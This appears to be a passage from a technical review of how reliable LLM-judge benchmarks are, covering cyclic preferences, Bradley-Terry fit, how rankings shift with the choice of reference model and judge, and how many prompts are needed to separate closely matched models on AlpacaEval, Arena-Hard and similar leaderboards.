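*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure, 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max on AlpacaEval. This is the share of answers that belong to a cluster linked by cycles, with ties also counted as links. If a judge ranks ten answers perfectly but calls the best and worst a tie, all ten fall into one cluster. The figure therefore can't be compared with a share of prompts or triples.

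### Cycles and the fit of Bradley-Terry scores

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, examined how cycles relate to Bradley-Terry scores. Eight small open judges, with about 3 to 9 billion parameters, compared summaries and chatbot replies in both orders. Qian and colleagues fitted one set of quality scores to all the judges together, but gave each judge its own divisor t:

chance that the judge prefers A to B = σ((s(A) − s(B)) / t)

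The larger a judge's t, the less its preferences respond to differences in the shared scores and the closer they stay to 50%. Judges that responded more sharply to the shared scores also tended to have fewer cycles. Across the eight judges, the correlation between 1/t and the share of triples without a cycle was 0.90 for summaries and 0.93 for replies. Some of this correlation is expected, because a judge whose preferences are all near 50% will produce many cycles through noise alone.

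Another test of the Bradley-Terry fit compares scores fitted to a judge's probabilities with scores fitted only to the winners. If the probabilities followed Bradley-Terry exactly, both sets of scores would give the same ranking. For Qwen2.5 7B's judgments of coherence, the ranking's correlation with human ratings was 0.45 using probabilities and 0.51 using only winners. The sizes of its preferences did not fit a single scale, and using them made the ranking agree less with human ratings.

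*Can LLMs Rank?* covers much larger tournaments, in which three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ranked between 325 and 698 people for housing or emergency care. It uses the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. In a large tournament, at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic, and choosing by coin toss produces about the same share. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, and a coefficient near 0 means the judge is no more consistent than coin tosses.

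The rate of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the tournaments grew, whereas it falls with size in the paper's Bradley-Terry simulations. The paper treats this as a departure from Bradley-Terry. But the smaller tournaments were random samples of people from the larger ones. Random sampling leaves the expected rate unchanged whatever process produced the verdicts, so this result isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry.

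### Inconsistency beyond noise

Changing the reference model can reverse a ranking unless strong stochastic transitivity holds, so tests of that condition are the most relevant here. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested it on seven open-weight models. Each model repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four categories: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and people to sacrifice in a traffic accident.

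For each triple in which A ranks above B and B above C, they measured how far A's win rate against C fell short of the larger of two other win rates, A's against B and B's against C. They then simulated how large the shortfalls would be if every choice came from a single ranking plus random noise. The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and for every combination of model and category when the wording and order of the question were held fixed.

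Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings, like a group of voters. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for three of the categories but about three rankings for jokes. The results show that language models can violate strong stochastic transitivity, but not how often they do so on a benchmark, because none of the categories involved comparing chatbot answers.

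*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found less support for a mixture of consistent rankings. GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 judged which of two moral violations was worse, in 12 sets of questions that covered six levels of severity in both presentation orders. Of the 60 combinations of model and set, 36 had no cycles in the majority choices, but only 13 were compatible with a mixture. Both results can be true because Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking, while Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could produce the choices.

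Averaging hid most of the inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the 12 sets, four of the five models had no cycles, and their rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Averaging often removes cycles, as it did for Xu and colleagues, but Llama 4 still had 11 cyclic triples out of 35.

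### Are stronger judges more consistent?

More capable judges usually have fewer intransitive preferences, although the relationship is loose. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, the larger model in each of the three families had fewer intransitive triples on both collections of texts. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, with no cycles in 10 of its 12 sets. But Brocai and Becker also summarise earlier work in which consistency did not rise steadily with capability, and even top models failed on about a quarter of difficult cases.

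Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that biases like this explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo had so few cycles without the tie band. Gemma 3 4B reversed its verdict on 78% of pairs of school texts when the order changed, but its final ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking about as well as GPT-5.4 nano's did (0.68 and 0.69).

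Training a judge to be more consistent may not make it much more accurate. When Yu and colleagues filtered cycle-causing comparisons out of a judge's training data, the share of its answers in cyclic clusters fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but its agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

A judge can have less transitive preferences than another and still produce more repeatable rankings. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest on three, but its rankings agreed most closely between two independent runs on all four.

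### Human raters

The classic evidence of intransitive choices in people comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments. In one, students saw two gambles at a time from a set of five and chose one. From the first gamble to the fifth, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in equal steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each gamble's chance of winning appeared as the shaded part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out.

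Some students usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when two gambles were similar, but the one with the better chance of winning when they differed widely. Those choices form a cycle. A judge of chatbot answers could produce a similar cycle by deciding between similar answers on style and between very different answers on correctness. Xu and colleagues suspect that language models shift criteria in this kind of way.

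Later researchers disputed whether these cycles were more than noise. Tversky had selected eight of 18 students because they showed signs of intransitivity in a preliminary session. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the choices with a test that allowed for sampling error, and found a significant violation for only one of the eight. In their broader reanalysis, Regenwetter and colleagues also found few violations beyond chance. Wasson and colleagues cite further studies in which human choices, including moral judgments, were transitive once the analysis allowed for variation. The evidence for cyclic preferences within one person is therefore weak, though these studies concern gambles and similar choices more than chatbot answers.

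Annotators who are each consistent can still produce majority cycles as a group, as in Condorcet's example. Chawla and colleagues found that the pooled human answers to the traffic dilemmas behaved like a mixture of about 2.6 rankings. In Liu and colleagues' theory, at least one majority cycle is almost certain when there are many answers. They also calculate that with three annotators, the chance that one answer beats all the others by a majority falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of answers n grows, so a hundred times as many answers makes such a winner about ten times less likely. With many annotators, the chance falls almost in proportion to 1/n.

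These rates assume that no answer has an overwhelming advantage, however many answers there are. That assumption is a poor fit for a leaderboard that runs from weak models to the best available. It is more plausible for models trained from the same starting model with different alignment methods, so majority cycles are a greater concern there.

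## How far do rankings move when only the reference model changes?

Ranking models by their win rates against a typical reference model reverses the order of about one pair in twenty, compared with a full round robin using the same judge. An unlucky choice of reference can reverse one pair in six. Most of the reversed pairs are close in quality, as are the models that papers on alignment methods compare.

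### Exact positions exaggerate the movement

Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the reference. Only four models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models kept their position between any two rankings, so about eight of the 20 moved.

This count treats a swap between two nearly equal neighbours like any other change, and eight models can move in very different ways:

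| What happens to the eight models | Pairs that change order, out of 190 | Kendall's tau between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs of neighbours swap places | 4 | 0.96 |
| One model falls seven places and seven models rise by one | 7 | 0.93 |
| Eight consecutive models reverse their order | 28 | 0.71 |

The 61% figure fits all three cases. Because there are no cycles between whole models, two models can appear in the wrong order only if both beat the reference or both lose to it. If the reference is the tenth-best of 20 models, 81 of the 190 pairs could be in the wrong order. If it is the best or the worst, 171 could be.

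Exact positions are also unstable on benchmarks that have no reference model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resamples the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The 80% range for each of the top two models runs from 1st to 6th place, and two models tied for 9th could each place from 5th to 21st.

### Three references on WildBench

WildBench allows a more direct comparison, because its developers score every model against three references. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, list those scores for 21 models. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues above.) Sorting the models by each set of scores gives three rankings with the same prompts and judge:

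| References | Pairs in opposite order, out of 210 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B Chat | 10 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B Chat | 6 | 0.94 |

Only eight of the 21 models have the same position in all three rankings, even though at least 95% of model pairs keep their order. Every reversal occurs within a group of three or four models with similar scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash moves furthest, from 5th place against GPT-4 Turbo to 7th against Claude 3 Haiku and 8th against Llama 2 70B Chat. Some of these changes may be noise, since each reference requires a new set of verdicts.

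### Twenty references on AlpacaEval

Xu, Gaur and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on AlpacaEval. They compared 46 models with each of 20 references on all 805 prompts, then measured how well each of the 20 rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's.

Tau ranged from 0.67 with ChatGLM2 6B as the reference to 0.79 with Yi 34B. Most references did about equally well, with 16 of the 20 between 0.72 and 0.76. ChatGLM2 6B is an outlier. It is a very weak model, with a win rate under 3% on the official AlpacaEval leaderboard. Without it, the lowest tau is 0.72.

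Two references can produce rankings that match the human ranking equally well but differ from each other. With 46 models there are 1,035 pairs, and a tau of 0.74 means that about 135 of them are in the opposite order from the human ranking. Two references that both reach 0.74 could reverse the same 135 pairs, or they could reverse entirely different ones, in which case their rankings would differ on about 270 pairs.

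The difference between two reference models' tau values sets a minimum for how many pairs their rankings order differently. For Yi 34B and ChatGLM2 6B, that minimum is about 63 pairs. The true number could be much higher, but we can't determine it from the published tau values.

### Human votes against a single reference

Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested whether reference dependence also occurs with human judges, since it might come from language-model judges alone. They used a public set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They used each of the ten models with the most votes in turn as the reference, keeping only the votes that involved it. They then compared the resulting rankings with the official one, which uses votes between all pairs.

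Agreement was much lower than on AlpacaEval. Tau ranged from 0.40 with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference to 0.58 with Claude Instant 1. This looks like strong evidence against AlpacaEval's choice of GPT-4 Turbo as its official reference.

However, much of the shortfall could come from having too few votes. The ten references had between 3,448 and 7,387 votes each, spread over as many as 63 opponents, an average of 55 to 117 votes per opponent, compared with 805 verdicts on AlpacaEval. With 55 to 117 votes, and ignoring ties, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 to 6.8 points.

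A rough calculation shows how far this noise alone would lower tau. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds exactly, so that the true ranking is the same under every reference. The Arena ratings of the 20 AlpacaEval references have a standard deviation of about 80 points, and a lead of 80 points means a win rate of 61%. If the 64 models are similarly spread, their true win rates against a middling reference have a standard deviation of about 11.3 points. With normally distributed win rates and a standard error of e points, the expected agreement between the observed and true rankings is

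tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r), where r = 11.3 / √(11.3² + e²)

| Votes per opponent | Standard error | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 4.6 points | 0.75 |
| 55 | 6.8 points | 0.66 |
| 29 (a quarter of 117) | 9.2 points | 0.56 |
| 14 (a quarter of 55) | 13.5 points | 0.44 |

If the votes were spread evenly, noise would reduce tau to about 0.7. But votes on Chatbot Arena are uneven, and some models may never have been compared with a given reference. If a typical model had only a quarter of the average number of votes against the reference, noise alone would produce values close to the observed 0.40 to 0.58.

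Sparse votes explain the differences between references less well, because the two references with the most votes were among those that agreed least with the official ranking. GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes and the lowest tau, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second most votes and the third-lowest tau. Uneven coverage could still explain some of this pattern, because a model with many votes may have faced only some of the other 63 models.

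Even with plenty of votes, changing the reference in this experiment would also change the prompts and the voters. The prompts and the judge stay fixed in the AlpacaEval and WildBench results, so those are better evidence about the effect of the reference itself.

GPT-4 Turbo ranked the models in the top quarter of the official ranking more accurately than any of the other nine references, but it was worse than the others on the rest. References were generally most accurate at ranking models close to their own level, and GPT-4 Turbo is itself in the top quarter.

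### Models within two points of each other

A high tau over a whole leaderboard can hide poor performance on the comparisons that matter most to researchers. Xu, Gaur and colleagues note that more than 90% of recent work on preference optimisation, the family of training methods including DPO, uses AlpacaEval as its only automatic evaluation of this kind. They put the typical reported improvement at about two points on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

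They therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of models whose benchmark scores were close:

| Benchmark | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval, without length control | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.87 means that the benchmark ranks 93% of model pairs in the same order as human voters do. At a tau of 0.20, the figure is only 60%, and random ordering would give 50%. A two-point lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the leading model.

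Some decline in agreement is inevitable for closely ranked models, because noise is more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one. The human ranking is also uncertain for these pairs, so disagreement doesn't always mean that the benchmark is wrong. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this uncertainty by leaving out pairs whose confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena overlapped. Agreement still fell sharply. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 for pairs within roughly 40 rating points, which is about the gap between Qwen1.5 72B and GPT-4-0314.

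Choosing a stronger or weaker reference didn't solve the problem. Xu, Gaur and colleagues divided their 20 AlpacaEval references into four groups by strength and recalculated tau for pairs of models within two points of each other. The group averages ranged from −0.01 to 0.14, so only about 50% to 57% of these pairs were in the right order.

Averaging over WildBench's three references looks more promising, but there are too few pairs to show that it helps. For models within two points of each other, tau was 0.46 with the averaged score and between −0.43 and 0.00 with the single references. Each of these values comes from only 6 to 11 pairs.

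The 60% figure may not apply exactly to a paper that compares two training methods. Models ranked close together on a leaderboard usually come from different developers and may differ greatly in style. Two models trained from the same starting model are more alike, which may make their scores easier to compare or give the judge fewer differences to base its choice on. The analysis contains too few such pairs to tell.

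### Comparing the choice of reference with the choice of judge

Evaluators usually take great care over the judge and accept the benchmark's default reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether that makes sense by extending their round robin of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0 to five judges, for a total of 866,250 judgments. Every model also served as a reference. The table gives tau with the human ranking, taken from their summary of the best and worst references:

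| Judge | Round robin | Best reference | Worst reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.562 | 0.371 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.505 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.505 | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.410 | 0.229 | 0.181 |

The best and worst references differ by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. In the round robin, the best and worst judges differ by 0.181, which the paper misprints as 1.81. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the reference matters about as much as the judge, and often more.

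"Often more" is doubtful because it rests on comparing the range across 22 references with the range across only five judges. If both varied equally and followed a normal distribution, the range across the references would still be about 1.6 times as large on average. The standard deviation is a fairer measure, and it is between 0.04 and 0.07 across the references, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across the judges. The two choices therefore have similar effects, though the judge's may be slightly larger.

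One reference, OpenAI's o3, also strongly affects the gaps. In the paper's lists of all 22 references, which differ a little from the summary, o3 has the lowest agreement with the human ranking under every judge. It was the strongest model in the set according to DeepSeek-V3, and it won so often that many prompts provided little information about the other models. Without o3, the gap between the best and worst references shrinks to between 0.13 and 0.20.

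The same lists show how far each reference moves the ranking from the one the same judge produced in a round robin. This is the cleanest measure of reference dependence, because the judge, the prompts and the tested models' answers stay the same. Average tau was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the five judges, so a typical reference reversed 11 to 15 of the 231 pairs. The worst case was o3 as the reference with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, where tau was 0.66, or about 39 reversed pairs.

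Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated this test on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Across reference models, tau with the round-robin ranking averaged 0.85. It was highest, at 0.96, with Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, which each reversed one of the 55 model pairs, and lowest, at 0.60, with Falcon 40B, which reversed 11.

A reference whose ranking differs more from the judge's round robin doesn't necessarily agree less with people. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was among the worst references by the first measure (0.84) but the second best by the second (0.57). It may have offset some of the judge's biases, or its result may be due to chance. The best result among 22 references will partly reflect chance, so the "best reference" column overstates what an evaluator could achieve by choosing a reference in advance.

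Using more prompts reduces part of the problem. For the four larger judges, the references' average agreement with the human ranking rose as Don-Yehiya and colleagues added prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it nearly matched the round robin's at around 600 prompts. The round robin's average barely changed, since it already had many comparisons per model. But o3 as a reference remained far behind even with all 750 prompts, so its poor performance in that role isn't just due to a shortage of data.

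### One good reference can nearly match a round robin

Gao and colleagues reached a more reassuring result. They ranked 18 models on Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts, once with GPT-4-0314 as the only reference and once with all pairs. The judge had to pick a winner and saw each pair in both orders. They then compared both rankings with Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Spearman, one reference | Spearman, all pairs | Tau, one reference | Tau, all pairs |
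|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.817 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o | 0.953 | 0.944 | 0.826 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.765 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.715 | 0.810 | 0.582 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.721 | 0.841 | 0.577 | 0.686 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, comparing all pairs directly put only about two more of the 153 pairs in the human order than using a single reference did. With GPT-4o, the single reference did slightly better. Gao and colleagues call a single reference "an efficient strategy" for most strong judges. With the weaker judges, the single reference put about seven or eight fewer pairs in the human order.

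The verdict format also mattered. When GPT-4 Turbo used five labels, as Arena-Hard's official judge does, its Spearman correlation was 0.946 using all pairs but 0.889 using one reference. GPT-4o's correlation barely fell in the same test, so the format doesn't affect every strong judge in this way.

This is compatible with the large gaps that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, because Gao and colleagues' table compares one reasonable reference with a round robin, while the gaps are between the best and worst of 22 references. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' own data, rankings from a typical reference agree with the human ranking almost as well as the round robin does, but rankings from a bad reference agree much less. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average tau with the human ranking was 0.480 for the 22 references and 0.495 for the round robin. The difference was no larger for the other four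 judges, and with Qwen3 8B the average reference did slightly better than the round robin.

Gao and colleagues also tried each of the 18 models as the reference. For most strong judges, agreement with the human ranking was lower when the reference was stronger. GPT-4-0314 was a capable model but not the strongest of the 18, so the good results with it as the reference don't show that any reference would have worked.

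The tested models also differed. Gao and colleagues tested 18 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to small open models such as Starling 7B, and most judges can order models that far apart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used more recent models, and even a round robin reached a tau of only 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking. If many of those models were close in quality, a change of reference could reverse more pairs.

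The original 20-model experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this account. Their round robin agreed better with the human ranking than AlpacaEval's single reference did. It raised tau from 0.63 to 0.68 without length control, a gain of five of the 190 model pairs, and from 0.82 to 0.86 with it, a gain of four. Some of the gain may come from the round robin's better control of position bias. With a single reference, length control alone corrected about 18 pairs, so ignoring answer length would reduce agreement far more than keeping AlpacaEval's reference.

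### Newer judges without a fixed reference

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) isolated the effect of the judge, using no fixed reference model. Han and Kim preregistered their predictions and analysis before collecting the main results. Five judges compared answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes, which covered 33 of the 36 possible model pairs. They then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to each judge's verdicts and to the human votes on the same answers.

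They predicted a median tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the human one. The actual median was 0.67:

| Judge | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 |

The range of 0.72 is far larger than any gap between references in the studies above, but most of it comes from GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or that setting caused Luna's poor result. Without Luna, the median rises to 0.78, still below their threshold, and the range shrinks to 0.22, close to the 0.18 among Don-Yehiya and colleagues' five judges.

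These numbers are also coarse because there are so few models. The difference between 0.89 and 0.67 amounts to only four of the 36 pairs. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with voters at random, as often as the real judges did, and every real judge's tau fell within the range that these random disagreements could produce.

Other parts of Han and Kim's data show that the disagreement was partly systematic. Luna scored Anthropic's models about 25 percentage points higher than human voters did in matchups against other companies' models. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both placed it fourth. Opus and Sonnet also agreed with voters less than the smaller Haiku judge did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than to presentation, but they didn't test this.

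Collecting more verdicts did little to bring the judges that disagreed most with voters into agreement with them. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs on which voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached the voters' conclusion on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, while Luna did not reliably reach it on 16 pairs at any sample size. None of these rankings relied on a fixed reference, so a round robin would not have removed the differences between the judges.

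## What happens when the reference model is far weaker or far stronger than the tested models?

When a reference model loses or wins nearly every comparison, an evaluator needs many more prompts to tell two similar models apart. If both models beat the reference about 95% of the time, the evaluator needs roughly five times as many prompts as when they beat it 50% of the time. Saved reference answers stay the same while new models improve, so even a well-chosen reference becomes less useful over time. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have both replaced their reference models.

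### Why close models are harder to separate near 0% and 100%

A reference model far weaker or far stronger than the tested models narrows the gaps between their win rates, as the earlier Bradley-Terry example showed. The noise also shrinks, because a model that wins 99% of the time gets the same verdict on nearly every prompt, but it shrinks more slowly than the gaps do.

Suppose models A and B both have a win rate of about p against the reference, and A's score is higher by a small amount d. The slope of the logistic function at that point is p(1 − p), so the gap between the two win rates is about d × p(1 − p). If there are no ties and all verdicts are independent, the standard error of that gap over N prompts is √(2p(1 − p) / N). Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

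d × √(N × p(1 − p) / 2)

To keep this ratio constant as p changes, N has to grow in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)).

Only prompts on which A and B get different verdicts are informative, because a prompt on which both beat the reference or both lose adds nothing to the gap between them. If the verdicts are independent and both models have a win rate near p, about 2p(1 − p) of the prompts are informative, which is half of them at p = 50% but only 2% at p = 99%. Under Bradley-Terry, A gets the better verdict on an informative prompt exactly as often as A would beat B head to head, whatever the reference. A far weaker or far stronger reference therefore leaves fewer informative prompts but doesn't make them misleading.

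Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to detect a 55% to 45% split. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the better model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the two are equal. Dividing 617 by the informative share gives the total number of prompts for a pair in which A would win 55% head to head:

| Win rate of both models | Gap between them | Informative prompts | Prompts needed | Compared with 50% |
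|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 50% | 1,230 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 18% | 3,430 | 2.8 times |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 9.5% | 6,490 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 0.2 points | 2% | 31,200 | 25 times |

The numbers are the same for a strong reference that holds both models to 10%, 5% or 1%.

Judge errors make saturation worse than the formula suggests. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer on a random 2% of prompts. A model whose true win rate is 99% then scores about 97%, and two thirds of its recorded losses are judge errors. The evaluator would need about 73 times as many prompts as at a 50% win rate, instead of 25 times as many. At a true win rate of 90%, the same error rate raises the multiple only from 2.8 to 3.2.

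Some error of this kind is realistic even for clear verdicts. When Yorke reran the same judge with the same instructions, outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts that had been ties and on about 5% of those with the largest margins.

### Even a middling reference leaves many pairs unseparated

A reference that suits one pair of models may not suit another, and with many models, no single reference can separate them all on one prompt. Suppose a judge compares 20 models with the reference and there are no ties. If k models win and 20 − k lose, the prompt separates k × (20 − k) of the 190 pairs:

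| Models that beat the reference | Pairs separated | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 53% |
| 15 | 75 | 39% |
| 18 | 36 | 19% |
| 19 | 19 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

A prompt can separate at most about half the pairs of models, and this limit approaches half as the number of models grows. If the judge's verdicts are transitive, a prompt reaches the limit when the reference's answer ranks in the middle. The verdicts then divide the other answers into a better half and a worse half, but don't show the order within each half. A round robin has no such limit because it compares every pair directly.

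Verdicts with more labels can separate more pairs of models. Allowing ties sorts the models into three groups, which can separate up to about two thirds of pairs, and five labels can separate up to about 80%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the informative share for each of their 22 references on Arena-Hard v2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The share was lowest for o3, at 45%, and highest for o3-mini, at 61%. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this set, had the second-lowest share, at 51%. Even with o3-mini as the reference, 39% of the comparisons between two models' verdicts provided no information about how the two models rank.

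o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that using it as the reference wastes two thirds of the evaluation budget. That seems to conflict with o3's informative share of 45%, since the remaining 250 prompts could supply at most 33 percentage points. The rest must come from the 500 prompts, where some models may have tied with o3 or lost less clearly than others. An ordinary win rate ignores how clearly a model lost, so the informative share may be below 45% for an evaluator who reports only win rates.

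### How many prompts a real comparison needs

Arena-Hard v2.0 is too small to detect a 55% to 45% split reliably. Don-Yehiya and colleagues divided the number of informative prompts they needed by the shares they had measured for o3-mini and o3:

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
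| 60% to 40% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% to 35% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% to 30% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60% to 40% split with either reference. Detecting the closest split would take about a third more prompts, even with the most informative reference.

These totals come from a sign test, which counts only which model got the better verdict on each informative prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also simulated the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the strength of each preference. At an informative share of 54%, it needed 930 prompts to detect the closest split, fewer than the sign test's 1,143 but still more than 750.

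Comparing similar models probably takes more prompts than calculated, because the calculation uses the average informative share over all pairs, and two similar models are more likely to get the same verdict than two very different ones. The calculation also uses a one-sided test, which suits an evaluator who has decided in advance which model should be better. A two-sided test would need about 27% more prompts.

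With o3-mini as the reference, a 55% to 45% split corresponds to a gap of at most 6.1 points in win rate. Papers on preference optimisation typically report improvements of only about two points. Detecting a gap that small could take up to about 9,400 prompts, or fewer if many of the differences are between a tie and a win or loss.

### The inverted U

If extreme references provide less information, mid-ranked ones should produce better rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by comparing each reference's position in the round robin with how well the ranking it produced agreed with the round robin's. Agreement was highest for references in the middle and lowest for those at the ends. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the reference reversed the round-robin order of about 5 of the 231 model pairs, compared with about 20 for Llama 4 Maverick and about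 21 for o3.

The evidence is more consistent for strong references than for weak ones. For all five judges, using o3 as the reference produced the ranking that differed most from the round-robin ranking. As a reference, Llama 4 Maverick was worse than average for three judges but better than average for the two GPT-OSS judges. This may be because Llama 4 Maverick wasn't equally close to the bottom of every judge's ranking.

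AlpacaEval's prompts test weak references better because the 11 models there included much weaker ones. Falcon 40B, one of these, was by far the worst reference. The second worst was GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the benchmark's own official reference. Using it reversed the order of about 6 of the 55 model pairs.

Informativeness explains much, but not all, of this pattern. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness accounts for 59% of the variation in how well the 22 references agreed with the round robin. Without o3, that share falls to about 49%. Qwen3 235B had an average informative share but still reversed about 18 pairs.

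The results for o3 also suggest another cause. Its informative share is about four fifths of the average, so 750 prompts with o3 should be roughly as useful as 600 with a typical reference. But a typical reference nearly matched the round robin with 600 prompts, and o3 did not come that close with 750.

One possible reason is that, with a very strong reference, the ranking depends on an unusual minority of prompts. If other models beat o3 mainly on certain kinds of request, those requests will largely determine the order, as coding did in the earlier example with a strong reference. Adding more prompts of the same kinds wouldn't fix this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the gap between o3's informative share and its results.

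A reference similar in strength to the tested models doesn't protect against the judge's biases, because win rates near 50% respond most to any advantage, including superficial ones. AlpacaEval's developers demonstrated this by changing only the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's reference. Its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64% when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 23% when they told it to be concise. These figures aren't adjusted for length, which would reduce the effect.

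A reference can also be too similar to a tested model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues point out that if two models share a base model and differ only slightly in training, the judge may have no sound reason to prefer either answer. The win rate will then be close to 50%, where resolution is best according to the formula, but the verdicts may mostly reflect noise.

### AlpacaEval's change of reference

AlpacaEval began in 2023 with a middling reference. In the short leaderboard that its developers still publish for the first version, five models score above text-davinci-003 and three score below it:

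| Model | Win rate | Prompts needed to separate two models at this level, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 5.6 times |
| Claude | 88.4% | 2.4 times |
| ChatGPT | 86.1% | 2.1 times |
| Guanaco 65B | 71.8% | 1.2 times |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.4% | 1.2 times |
| text-davinci-003 (reference) | 50.0% | 1 |
| AlpacaFarm PPO | 41.2% | 1.03 times |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 1.3 times |
| text-davinci-001 | 15.2% | 1.9 times |

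This reference worked well for models that differed so much. The developers calculated that 150 of the 805 prompts were enough to separate 74 of the 78 pairs in a slightly longer list of models.

GPT-4 lost to the reference model, text-davinci-003, on only about 38 prompts, which left little room for a better model to show an improvement. Under Bradley-Terry, a model that beat GPT-4 in 55% of direct comparisons would score 96.1% against text-davinci-003, only 0.8 points above GPT-4's score, which has a standard error of 0.7 points.

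On 3 January 2024, AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model. Its developers wanted a more challenging benchmark and a metric that "better reflects the current state of the art". They also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, shortened the judge's output to a single token and replaced yes-or-no preferences with probabilities. Length control became the default on 12 March 2024.

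The new version agrees better with human voters. Across all pairs of models, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena was 0.58 for the old version and 0.82 for the new one without length control. For models within two points of each other, tau was −0.14 for the old version and 0.32 for the new one. Saturation would produce this pattern, but the new judge and scoring may explain part of the improvement.

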